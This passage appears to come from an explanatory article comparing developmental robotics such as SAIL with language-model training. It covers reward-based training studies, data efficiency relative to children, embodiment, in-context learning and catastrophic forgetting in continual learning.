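Yang Yue and colleagues reported a less encouraging result the same year. Models trained by reward solved more problems at the first attempt than the models they started from, but the original models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts at each problem. This suggests that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. A team at Nvidia replied that longer training on more varied problems produced solutions that the original model never found. The findings are compatible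 if short training mainly selects among existing methods and longer, more varied training builds on them. All three studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, in which the balance between selecting and building may differ.

### Whether pretraining is a kind of development

Pretraining meets part of the 2001 proposal, because the people who write a pretraining program don't need to know whether users will ask about law or cooking. The white paper lists six properties of a developmental program. The table's ratings of language models are judgements.

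| Property | SAIL | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written for particular inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, mainly text |
| Program not specific to any task | Yes, apart from a few built-in behaviours | Yes in pretraining, less so in later training |
| Tasks unknown to the programmers | In principle | Partly, since developers train for some known uses |
| Forms its own internal categories | Yes | Yes |
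| Learns while it acts | Yes | Only within its current input |
| Keeps learning new tasks | A few shown | Usually not after training ends |

One objection to the comparison is that language models need far more data than children do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

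Evolution is often compared to pretraining, and the human genome could specify a very efficient learning program and some useful starting biases for the child. But it cannot contain anything like the detail of trillions of words, because its roughly three billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes.

Children also learn from what they see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. He uses the figure to argue that text alone is too poor a source, but it also weakens the claim that children learn from very little data. However, much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn to speak, so sight can't explain the whole difference in language learning between children and models.

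In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one young child, along with the words spoken nearby. The model learned to match some common words with pictures. This shows that a general learning method can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, but conversation requires much more than matching words with pictures.

The order of learning seems to affect models less than the comparison with childhood would suggest. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, several teams arranged the training text from simple to difficult, but most gained little from it. SAIL's skills did depend on order, because the robot had to find an object before it could learn to reach for it.

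In the white paper, Weng and colleagues also object to learning without a body. They write that a neural network which only receives data edited by people "does not develop its mind", even if it learns step by step. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein partly supports them. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and pulled another along in a small basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked developed normal visual control of its movements.

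The experiment is good evidence that animals need to act in order to learn to guide their actions by sight. It doesn't show that law or algebra requires a body, and language models have learned a great deal about both from text. The objection is stronger for physical tasks. The six models that Prunty and colleagues profiled did worst on questions about whether objects continue to exist, as one would expect if text is a poor substitute for handling things. Robots and simulated agents can give a pretrained model the missing experience, so the objection applies only to training on text alone.

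The remaining difference is that a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, while a child's brain keeps changing. A model can still learn in context, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its parameters. But what it learns this way does not last by itself, so in this respect a deployed model is more like Henry Molaison, who could not store new facts, than like a child.

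Researchers in *continual learning* try to build models that can keep learning without losing what they already know. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented SEAL, a method in which a language model writes study notes on a new passage and then trains on them. After training, the model correctly answered more questions about the passage without having it in view. But as it studied more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones, a known problem called catastrophic forgetting.

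The older robots partly avoided forgetting by keeping their knowledge in separate places. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor for this reason, and SAIL could add branches to its memory tree for new situations. But separate predictors can't easily improve one another, whereas shared parameters let a language model use what it learned from one subject in another. To keep developing as a child does, a machine would need to store new skills without damaging old ones, while still letting each improve the others.
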